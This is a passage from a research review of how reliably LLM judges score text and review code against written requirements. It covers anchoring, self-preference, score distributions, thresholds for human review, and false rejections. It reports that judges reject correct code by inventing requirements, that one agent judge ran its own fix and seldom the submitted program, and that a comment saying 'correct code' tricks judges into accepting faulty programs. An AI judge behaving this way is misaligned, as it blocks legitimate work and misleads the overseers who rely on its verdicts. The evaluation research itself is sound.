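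The researchers then asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so with over 90% accuracy. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

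Panickssery and colleagues consider this evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference. The models are old, and no test settles whether a summary is correct, so the size of the effect may not carry over to code. Norman and colleagues did not measure self-preference, so their study can't show whether it has shrunk along with verbosity bias. A simple precaution is to leave the generator's name out of the judge's prompt, though a model may still recognise its own style.

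### Earlier scores

Psychologists use the term anchoring for people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. A model judge can see such a number when a pipeline sends back a revised program for review along with the previous score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, with scores from 0 to 5 and a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark.

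Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the revision note and earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped by 0.71 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. On the one task that the researchers examined closely, seeing a note and score lowered GPT-4.1's scores, and it hardly mattered whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

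The average drop for code review was only 0.05 points, against about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. That is encouraging for this report's subject, but it is based on only five code reviews. The judges' behavior is also defensible to some extent, since they weren't told that the scores were random, and a human reviewer might reasonably take a colleague's earlier rejection into account. But a second opinion is less useful if it is influenced by the first.

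A second experiment used 441 marketing messages people had labelled as compliant with policy, drifting from it or prohibited. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these errors when it saw only the message, and 11% when it also saw the wrong label. On messages the older model had classified correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. Anchoring can therefore lead to false acceptances as well as false rejections, depending on the earlier verdict.

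Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier verdicts removed the loss of accuracy in that last test. In a separate test on scores, the same kind of warning did not help, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the shift larger. Leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt is safer. The study included no 2026 models as judges, so it can't show whether anchoring has weakened since.

### References that judges override or trust too much

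A reference answer helped GPT-4 grade mathematics, but GPT-4 had written that reference itself, so the test did not cover references that contradict what the judge learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested such conflicts by replacing the correct references for factual questions with wrong ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, the reference might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, or to somebody who never played football. The judge's instructions were to grade answers only by the reference, so it should have accepted an answer that matched the new name.

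Many judges didn't consistently grade against the reference answer they were given. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the swapped reference. The drop nearly disappeared when the swapped reference agreed with the judge's own answer, which suggests that the judges could do the task but favored their own answers over the reference. Larger models were not consistently better. A stronger instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's accuracy loss on those questions from 49 to 34 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.

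This weakness is much smaller in at least one newer model, GPT-5, which never lost more than 2.8 points in the main tests. Built-in reasoning also seems to help, since Qwen-3-30B fell to 49% on the science questions without it but only to 85% with it.

Lee and colleagues tested only factual questions, but written policies often contain rules that differ from common practice. If a company allows refunds for 400 days, a judge might reject a correct translation of the rule because 30 days is more common. A team could test for this by including a few unusual but correct rules in the examples it uses to check its judge.

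Judges can also rely too much on supplied information. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges checked whether documents were still current. When they also received an incomplete record, they missed problems they had caught from the texts alone. Warning Gemini and GPT-5.5 that the record was incomplete, or giving it less authority, led them to catch most or all of those problems again. But their false alarms also returned to about their earlier level, so they seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts instead of weighing the two. The study compared wordings on only 24 pairs, so it could have missed small effects.

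### Stress tests and new versions

Studies of one bias at a time may miss the weakness that matters for a particular judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation that runs several tests on whatever judge and grading instructions a team uses. The tool alters answers with known grades. Some alterations should change the verdict, such as rewriting an answer so that it breaks the rules. Others should not, such as paraphrasing the answer, changing its length, or adding blank lines and extra spaces. The tool also submits identical answers repeatedly to check whether the verdict stays the same.

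The team tested it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama 4 model, using four benchmarks, and found that no judge was reliable in every test. The judges were fairly stable on two benchmarks with mostly yes-or-no verdicts about harmful content, but much less stable when grading school essays from 1 to 6. On most of the benchmarks, changes in layout reduced reliability more than changes in wording did.

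One test resembles the review of a coding agent's work. The tool altered records of AI agents' actions so that they contained a subtle violation, and people checked and often edited the results. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 violations, and the other three judges caught 14 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised more false alarms than the others, wrongly flagging 4 of 16 records that the team had corrected. With so few cases, the differences between models could easily be chance, but missing five of 16 violations would worry anyone who relied on the judge to block them. Opus 4.5 had replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score, so a pipeline that read only the score would often have recorded a verdict that the explanation didn't support.

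Because biases vary so much between models, a team has to retest its judge after upgrading it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that a newer judge may be stricter or more lenient than the old one and may rank items differently. It recommends first running the new judge on a fixed set of examples from the team's own field. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, the team can adjust for that. If the ranking has changed, the team needs to rescore the old items, and if the new judge no longer separates good items from bad ones, the team shouldn't use it.

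## What does the full distribution of a judge's scores show that a single verdict hides?

A judge that prints a score of 4 has also calculated a probability for every other score it could have printed. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. At the step where the judge prints its score, the probabilities of the allowed scores, such as "1" to "5", form the judgment distribution once they are rescaled to add up to 1. Greedy decoding prints the most likely score, called the mode, and discards the rest of the distribution.

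The mean of the distribution uses all of it. If p₁ is the probability of a score of 1, p₂ that of a score of 2, and so on up to the highest score K, then

mean = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + K × p_K.

Suppose a judge scores two programs on a five-point scale (the numbers are invented):

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0% | 5% | 10% | 60% | 25% | 4 | 4.05 |
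| Program B | 10% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 5% | 4 | 3.30 |

Programs A and B both have a printed score of 4, but the judge gave B a 20% chance of scoring 1 or 2, compared with 5% for A. A team that keeps only the printed scores has no reason to review B first.

### Mean against mode

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how much this discarded information helps a judge pick the better of two answers. They used GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B) as judges. The test set had 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning questions, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which human voters agreed unanimously. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point.

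The judges either scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, or saw both answers together and then scored them or named a winner. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Some of the largest gains came when judges scored answers separately. In that setting, without written reasoning, switching from the mode to the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama.

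Ties explain nearly all of this gain. GPT-4o gave both answers the same most likely score in 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time. A tie counts as half a point, so raising that to 0.72 points on 17% of the pairs adds about 3.7 percentage points, close to the full gain of 4 points. Llama tied on 35% of pairs, so it had more to gain.

A finer scale doesn't solve the problem. When the scale ran from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's modes tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than before, perhaps because the model tends to give a few round numbers. Rounding the mean to the nearest whole score worked much better, with ties falling from 16% to 3%. No single scale is best in every case, either. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tried five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each agreed best with human ratings for at least one combination of model and dataset.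 The mean also beat the mode in most of the paper's runs.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried risk-averse scores, which penalise an answer for the chance that it is bad. One version subtracts the lower semi-deviation from the mean. The lower semi-deviation is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean, with scores above the mean counted as zero. In the example, program A drops from 4.05 to 3.48 and program B from 3.30 to 2.45, so the gap between them widens. In the experiments, this version improved on the plain mean by at most 0.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and Llama on the 1–9 scale. A cruder version takes the score at the first percentile, so even a 1% chance of a very low score counts. It beat the median by 5 points for Llama on MT-Bench but did slightly worse than the median for GPT-4o on RewardBench. Risk-averse scoring seems better suited to code review, where one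 serious fault can outweigh many good qualities, but the study measured only which answer people preferred.

When a judge compares two answers, the distribution also helps with position bias. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer comes first, giving A a 95% probability when A is first and B a 55% probability when B is first. The two verdicts cancel out, but the average probability for A is (95% + 45%) / 2 = 70%. When Llama wrote its reasoning and then chose either answer or a tie, averaging the probabilities from both orders before picking a winner raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 57% to 73%.

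Only GPT-4o ranked whole lists of answers. In that setting, the mean and the mode were about equally accurate, at 86% and 87% on MT-Bench when the model produced the list directly. The mean was still closer to how strongly people preferred one answer, with a mean squared error of 0.133 against 0.168 for the mode.

### What written reasoning does to the spread

Asking a judge to explain itself before scoring narrows the distribution of its scores. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single answers averaged about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 points with one. Explaining first often made the judges worse. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used the mean of a judge's score distribution, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons. For judges scoring answers separately on RewardBench, leaving it out improved Llama's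 results by 6.6 percentage points but GPT-4o's by only 0.6.

Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong with a program and scoring it 4, and a 40% chance of noticing a missing condition and scoring it 2. Across all the explanations it might write, the scores are split and average 3.2. But in any single run, the judge writes one explanation and then scores the program to match it. If that explanation reports nothing wrong, the score distribution might put 98% on a 4. That distribution shows how sure the judge is of the score given that explanation, but leaves out the 40% chance that it would have written a different one.

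Reasoning did help small models pick the better of two responses. Without it, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75% to 33%. The study tested only one reasoning prompt per task, and it predates current models that reason at length.

The case for reasoning is much stronger for code. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra, running at low reasoning effort, with Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict with probabilities and writes no text. The two scored within about two points of each other on chat quality, but Jev trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. Both were almost perfect on RewardBench's code-repair pairs, where the bug is visible in the text. Jev was 21 points behind on problems from LiveCodeBench, where a judge has to trace what the program does. The models differ in more than reasoning, so this isn't a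 clean test of it. Still, a judge of code should probably reason first, and a team then has to find another way to recover the spread of scores that reasoning removes.

### Asking the same judge again

The simplest way to estimate the distribution of a judge's verdicts is to run the judge several times at a temperature above 0, so that it can write different explanations, and count the verdicts. This works even when a service returns only text without probabilities, but the estimate is rough. If a judge would approve a program in 70% of runs, the share of approvals in five runs has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. With 20 runs, the standard error is still about 10 points.

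Verdicts can change even at temperature 0. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and repeated the test with nothing changed. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but 21% of the individual outcomes changed between a win, a tie and a loss. Most of the changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved toward one model and 49 toward the other. These changes matter less for ranking models than for a pipeline that merges or blocks code, because the pipeline acts on each verdict separately.

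Close calls changed most often when the judge was rerun. About 43% of exact ties changed, compared with roughly 5% of strong preferences. Changes were also more common when the judge reasoned first (18% to 21%) than when it gave only a verdict (2% to 7%). This fits the example above, since a different explanation can lead to a different verdict. The steadier setups also declared many more ties, so they weren't necessarily better.

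Some judges change their verdicts between identical runs far more often than others. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 and found flip rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where it ever changed its verdict. The instability may come from how cloud services process many requests together, though the study did not test this. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge.

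For pass-or-fail checks, a team can run the judge several times and accept the work only if every run passes it. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), requiring three passes in three runs raised agreement with the correct verdicts from 85% to 89% for GPT-OSS and from 81% to 85% for Gemma, both of which tended to pass too many proofs. The rule did not help DeepSeek, whose errors were more balanced. Repetition removes only mistakes that vary from run to run, so a proof will still pass if the judge misses its flaw every time.

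### Whether the spread means anything

The spread of a judge's scores may not match how much people disagree. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained judges to match the distribution of people's labels, using items that several people had labelled. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ) over all labels, where pᵢ is the share of people who chose label i and qᵢ is the probability the judge gave it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it becomes large when the judge gives almost no probability to a label that many people chose.

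The training objective combined this divergence with a standard penalty for missing the most common label. Because a handful of people give only a rough estimate of the range of opinion, training also used slightly altered versions of the human distribution, chosen to be as difficult as possible for the judge. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the divergence for Qwen2.5-7B was 2.08 before training, 0.72 after ordinary training on the most common label, and 0.31 with the new method. Accuracy was nearly the same for the two kinds of training, at 92.6% and 93.0%, so the new method's gain was almost entirely in matching the spread of human labels.

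Training a judge to match the spread of human labels could help with a requirement such as "remove duplicates", where disagreement among readers reveals an ambiguity. It is less suitable where there is a right answer that people often miss. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment accepted about half of the incorrect assertions, and a judge trained to match them would give those assertions about a 50% chance of being correct. Most datasets also have only one label per item, so they contain no spread to learn from.

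### Choosing a threshold

In a pass-or-fail check, the distribution reduces to one number. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, define it as

p(YES) = P(YES tokens) / (P(YES tokens) + P(NO tokens)),

where each P adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express that verdict. The printed verdict shows little more than whether p(YES) is above 50%. A team that can read the number can set a stricter threshold. The table extends the invented judge from the first section, which reviewed 100 correct and 100 faulty artifacts:

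| Approve if p(YES) is at least | Correct artifacts approved | False rejections | False acceptances | Faulty share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 20 | 10 | 11% |
| 80% | 65 | 35 | 5 | 7% |
| 95% | 40 | 60 | 2 | 5% |

A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but rejects more correct work. Sending uncertain cases to a person avoids some of those rejections. Suppose a false acceptance costs $1,000, a false rejection $100 and a human review $20, and that the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that the work is correct, automatic approval has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $1,000, which is below $20 when p is above 98%. Automatic rejection has an expected cost of p × $100, which is below $20 when p is under 20%. Cases with p between 20% and 98% should go to the reviewer.

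This calculation works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the artifacts with a p(YES) of 90% are correct. Calibration depends on the task. A correction that Li and colleagues fitted on a small sample improved Jev's probabilities on one benchmark and made them worse on two others.

A team can instead choose the threshold directly from labelled examples of its own work. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence was at least 90% and otherwise asked GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, this method sent 31% to GPT-6. It was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. The right threshold varied widely between benchmarks. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, the method didn't need to send GPT-6 any pairs on RewardBench, but it had to send 90% of them on JudgeBench.

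*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee by choosing a threshold at which, with 95% confidence, the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a set limit. To support a 5% limit at a threshold fixed in advance, a team needs at least 59 accepted labelled examples without a single error. A strict limit can also greatly reduce the number of verdicts accepted. In the paper's tests, four small judges checked answers to factual questions, with a web search when they were unsure. At a 5% limit, they could accept no more than 21% of cases on any of the four datasets, and often almost none. At a 20% limit, they accepted at least 86% on the easiest dataset. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled examples, so a new generator can invalidate it. It also covers all wrong verdicts together, so a team worried about false acceptances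 would need to set a separate limit for approvals.

The number of available reviewers often limits how many cases people can check. Gulati and Wunder show that the faulty share of the unreviewed artifacts is f × (1 − R) / (1 − b), where f is the share of all artifacts that are faulty, b is the share that people review, and R is the share of faulty artifacts that are reviewed. If 10% of artifacts are faulty and people have time to review 5%, then even with a perfect ranking they find only half of the faulty artifacts, and 5.3% of the unreviewed ones are faulty.

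The same study found that even p(YES) leaves out information. The researchers trained a small classifier on the judge's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it reaches its verdict. When only 5% of answers could be reviewed, the classifier caught between 1 and 23 percentage points more of the errors in mathematics answers than p(YES) did. The classifier needs labelled examples and access to the judge's internals, and it did worse on a different set of problems.

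### Confident mistakes

All of these methods depend on the judge's scores being more spread out when its verdict is wrong. If the judge overlooks the missing condition in a sorting specification, it has no evidence of an error, so its score distribution will be as narrow as for a correct specification. Written reasoning, repeated runs and stricter thresholds may then all fail to prevent the false acceptance.

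Even strong models are often confident when they are wrong. Li and colleagues asked GPT-6 to state its confidence and found that it was at least 90% confident in 41% of its errors on RewardBench and 25% of those on JudgeBench. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 53% and 68%. In another test, three judges had to detect made-up content in general answers without a source to check against. They were right only 54% to 56% of the time, with an average confidence above 90%. Jev's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so no confidence threshold would have helped filter out its errors.

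Adding another judge may not expose these errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 96% of other models' verdicts on Jev's most confident errors gave the same wrong answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors were independent.

Reviewers are also least likely to see the errors a judge makes with confidence. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) describes a system that accepted a label when two judges were confident and agreed, and sent the other cases to people. In 46 cases, both judges wrongly found no matching record. None of these was among the 367 cases in the review queue, so people could find them only by also checking a sample of the accepted labels.

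## How well do model judges decide whether code meets a written requirement?

Jin and Chen tested the simplest version of this task, in which a judge receives a requirement and one short program and classifies the program as meeting the requirement or not. For each of more than 700 tasks from three public sets of programming problems (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), they paired a correct program with a buggy one. The five judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two smaller open models) could not run the code.

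Each judge was tested with three prompts. The shortest asked only for a YES or NO verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the full prompt asked for both plus a corrected program. The longer prompts made most judges reject more programs. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs with the shortest prompt, 59% with the second, and 73% with the full prompt. It also accepted fewer buggy programs, but it had accepted few to begin with. On MBPP, switching from the shortest prompt to the full one removed nearly all of GPT-4o's 19 false acceptances but raised its false rejections from 184 to 451.

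The effect was smaller for other models. Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 26% to 36%, and Gemini's rose from 26% to 34%. Mistral Small accepted more of the buggy HumanEval programs when asked to explain its verdicts, 15% instead of 7%.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by their main complaint. Almost half were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an input that would show it. Another 14% relied on a condition that the requirement didn't contain, 13% were claims of a mistake at a boundary (such as < where ≤ was needed), and 12% were based on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. The judges' verdicts sometimes contradicted their explanations. When this happened, GPT-4o had mostly rejected code that its explanation described as fine, while Gemini had mostly approved code after describing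 a fault in it.

### Running the judge's own fix

A judge that answers the full prompt with NO also supplies a corrected program, and a computer can run that. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs, which GPT-4o generates from the requirement. The results decide whether the rejection stands:

| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
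|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Approves the program, since the fix changed nothing |
| Passes | Fails | Approves the program, since the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Asks the judge again, up to twice, and otherwise keeps the rejection |

On average across the five models, the filter cut false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose by at most 2.5 percentage points.

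These results somewhat overstate the filter's usefulness, because it relies on the tests that came with the benchmark. A team that has good tests for a new program can run them directly and needs a judge less. Comparing the program with its fix on new inputs is probably more useful, because it can show whether the two behave differently without anyone having to know the right output.

### Checking the labels

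Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* with six newer models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Farrag used the same programs and prompts, but first checked whether the programs labelled correct were correct.

The worst problem was in MBPP. The released test code put its assertions inside a function and never called it, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag called the function, none of the buggy programs passed, and 26 of the 533 programs labelled correct failed. The 533 pairs also covered only 91 different requirements, so a single bad label could count many times. Eight faulty programs labelled correct appeared 46 times in total. More than half of the distinct buggy programs in MBPP didn't compile, mostly because of indentation errors, which the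 prompts tell the judge to ignore. At least 28 of them appeared correct apart from their indentation, so a judge that followed its instructions and approved them would have been marked wrong.

Farrag scored the judges against three sets of labels. The released labels are the original ones. The audited set drops programs that didn't compile or whose labels a stronger set of tests contradicted or couldn't check, and adds Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. For the adjudicated set, Farrag compared disputed programs with their written requirements, including every program labelled correct that a judge had rejected under the full prompt. The table shows the share of correct programs rejected:

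| Judges and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, released labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, released labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The 60.7% and 20.3% figures use the same labels and scoring, so the labels can't explain the drop between them. Better models probably explain much of it, but the sampling settings and system prompts also changed, and the study can't separate their effects. The drop from 20.3% to 5.9% comes mostly from the labels, although the last two rows also include Java and use a different averaging method.

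Many of the apparent false rejections were correct. Farrag found real defects in 79 of the 424 programs that had passed the audit. He found 39 of the 79 by examining all 135 programs that judges had rejected under the full prompt, and in 29 cases a judge had already named the defect in its explanation.

The adjudicated rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that judges had rejected. The rates also depend on how strictly one reads a requirement. Some programs failed only at a numeric limit, such as when an integer became too large for Java to store. If these programs count as correct, the false rejection rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

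On the audited labels, all six models still rejected more correct programs when the full prompt required them to explain and fix, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. With adjudicated labels, the increase was 2.2 points. The full prompt raised false rejections by roughly half in both studies, but that increase matters much less when few correct programs are rejected to begin with. The false acceptance rate hardly changed, at 1.0% for a verdict alone and 0.8% with the full prompt.

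The averages combine models with very different error rates. With the full prompt and audited labels, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5% of correct programs, while GPT-6 Luna rejected 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 4%, compared with 19% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

### One hundred submissions

Farrag's adjudicated rates give a rough idea of what a team would see. If developers submit 100 programs and 10 are buggy, the judge rejects an average of 3.3 of the 90 correct programs (3.7%) when asked only for a verdict, and 5.3 (5.9%) with the full prompt.

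| Per 100 submissions, 10 of them buggy | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Fixes that pass the task's tests | none | 9.2 |

With the full prompt, the judge raises two more false alarms than with the shorter one and catches practically no additional bugs, but it gives developers an explanation and a proposed fix for nearly every bug. Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections identified the planted bug. The fixes passed the task's tests in 93% of those reviews, or 85% where the strongest test suites were available. A pipeline that reads only the verdict doesn't use the explanations or fixes, so it is better off with the shorter prompt.

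By the formula in the first section, only about one in a thousand approved programs would be faulty with either prompt. Rejections are much less reliable, since about a quarter of the rejected programs are correct with the shorter prompt and about a third with the full one. Applying the proposed fixes automatically would be unwise, because when judges rejected programs that adjudication had not shown to be defective, 35 of their 121 fixes failed the tests or didn't run. At that rate, automatic repair would break one or two working programs in every 100 submissions.

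### What execution results changed

Running code should help a judge, but how much depends on what gets run. Farrag ran the examples printed in each requirement and showed the judges the results. This lowered false rejections by 1.5 percentage points and false acceptances by 0.5 on the audited labels. On the adjudicated labels, false rejections fell by 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Printed examples usually cover ordinary inputs, so running them probably reveals little about how these programs fail on unusual ones.

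The filter also had a smaller effect than before. It reversed 62 of 195 false rejections of audited Python programs, which cut the false rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6%. In 39 of the 62 cases, the fix behaved the same as the original program on every generated input. The choice of tests made little difference. The rate was the same when the filter had only the examples printed in the requirement, so teams without hidden tests can also benefit from it.

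Many of the rejections that the filter kept were justified. In 64 cases, the supposedly correct program and its fix gave different outputs on an input that the requirement allowed. The requirement supported the fix's output in 57 of these cases and the original program's output in two.

Farrag also tried a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.2 Astra, which was allowed to run Python. It accepted none of 157 buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones, or 18%. Being able to run code didn't prevent these rejections because the agent almost never ran the submitted program. The logs show that it used commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of them it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran the program as submitted once. Teams that give a judge an interpreter should check what it runs, or run the submitted program themselves and give the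 judge the output.

### Hardware modules and the order of the answer

The same lopsided errors appear in hardware design. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, gave 12 models short modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of the 114 specifications came with a correct module and a buggy one, and a simulator had confirmed which was which. The judges saw one module at a time. These are six of the 12:

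| Judge | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |

The 12 models wrongly rejected between 2% and 59% of correct modules, and 11 of them accepted at most 3.5% of buggy ones. Judges misapplied Verilog's rules, objected to legal syntax, or invented requirements about timing and reset style. A judge that rejects most code also catches most bugs, sometimes for the wrong reason. For example, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected a module with a faulty reset but blamed a legal language feature and never mentioned the reset.

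Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. In 15 responses, the model gave a verdict and then reasoning that supported the opposite one. Gemma 4, for example, approved a module and then wrote that it computed XOR instead of the specified XNOR. Mahmud tested two changes on the three models that gained most from a revised prompt. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Keeping the verdict first but telling the model to trace the logic step by step afterward lowered accuracy by about a point. Combining the two changes worked best, and raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%.

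This helps explain why asking for explanations made the verdicts worse in Jin and Chen's experiment, where the prompts also put the verdict first. Asking for a fix may also have led the models to assume the code was broken. The order probably matters less for models that reason at length before they answer, whose results changed little in Mahmud's tests.

Taking the majority of five answers from the same model didn't help, because 93% to 94% of the modules received five identical verdicts.

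Some labels were wrong here too. Mahmud found that six modules labeled as buggy had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Before they were removed, these modules accounted for half of all apparent false acceptances. All 12 judges disagreed with the label on one other module, whose specification turned out not to match the reference solution, so a label that every judge disagrees with is worth checking.

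### Harder problems

The best judges all do well on short exercises, so their accuracy on difficult code is a better measure of their limits. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-contest problems, one right and one wrong in each pair. The pairs cover writing code, repairing code and writing unit tests, which are small tests of a single function. Models wrote all the answers, and the contest's tests or known outputs determined which were right.

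Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 26 judges, scoring 82% on code generation, 85% on repair and 79% on unit tests. Guessing would score 50%. Judges that didn't reason at length, including a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically for judging, stayed below 60% on average. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that reasons, reached 66%. These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

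Accuracy also varied with which model wrote the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 90% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but in 73% of pairs it had written itself. The two sets used different problems, so the gap doesn't show that Gemini is worse at judging its own code. Some judges also showed position bias, and swapping the order of the two answers changed their accuracy by up to 14 percentage points.

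Asking judges to score each program separately from 1 to 5 worked badly because the two programs in a pair got the same score about half the time. Teams that use a five-point scale for a yes-or-no question may have a similar problem.

However, some of the programs labelled correct were probably wrong. The contest problems came from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that when model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests were rerun on the website LeetCode, it found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. A judge that detects such an error may be scored as mistaken, as in MBPP.

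A team without tests can have a model write some instead of asking it to judge the code. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, compares the two approaches and finds that both struggle on harder problems. To write tests, the model must predict correct outputs, which is difficult for the same reasons as judging the program. A method that combined test generation with the model's implicit judgement did consistently better than either alone. The model also produced more accurate and varied test suites when it wrote the tests in sequence instead of independently.

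### Names and comments

A judge should give the same verdict on two programs that do the same thing. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested this on 2,000 contest programs that people had written in five languages, half of them correct and half wrong. They removed all the comments and then made changes that didn't affect what the programs did. These are GPT-4o's error rates on the Python programs:

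| Change to the program | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 36.9% |
| Comment that says "correct code" | 7.8% | 49.0% |
| Comment that says a beginner wrote it | 20.4% | 29.0% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 39.5% | 17.5% |
| Variables renamed to random letters | 12.7% | 44.6% |

A two-word comment claiming that the code was correct led GPT-4o to accept almost half of the faulty programs. The same comment had an even stronger effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Adding unused functions could also lead a judge to accept faulty code. Eight such functions reduced the share of faulty programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correctly from 64% to 47%. Telling Gemini to write test cases before judging made misleading comments less harmful, but the claim of correctness had about the same effect as before. The instruction also lowered overall accuracy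 on unaltered programs from 72% to 67%.

These judges are old by now, but models that reason at length still have the problem. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in the July 2026 version of their study that all the models they tested were sensitive to variable names, misleading comments and the order of answers.

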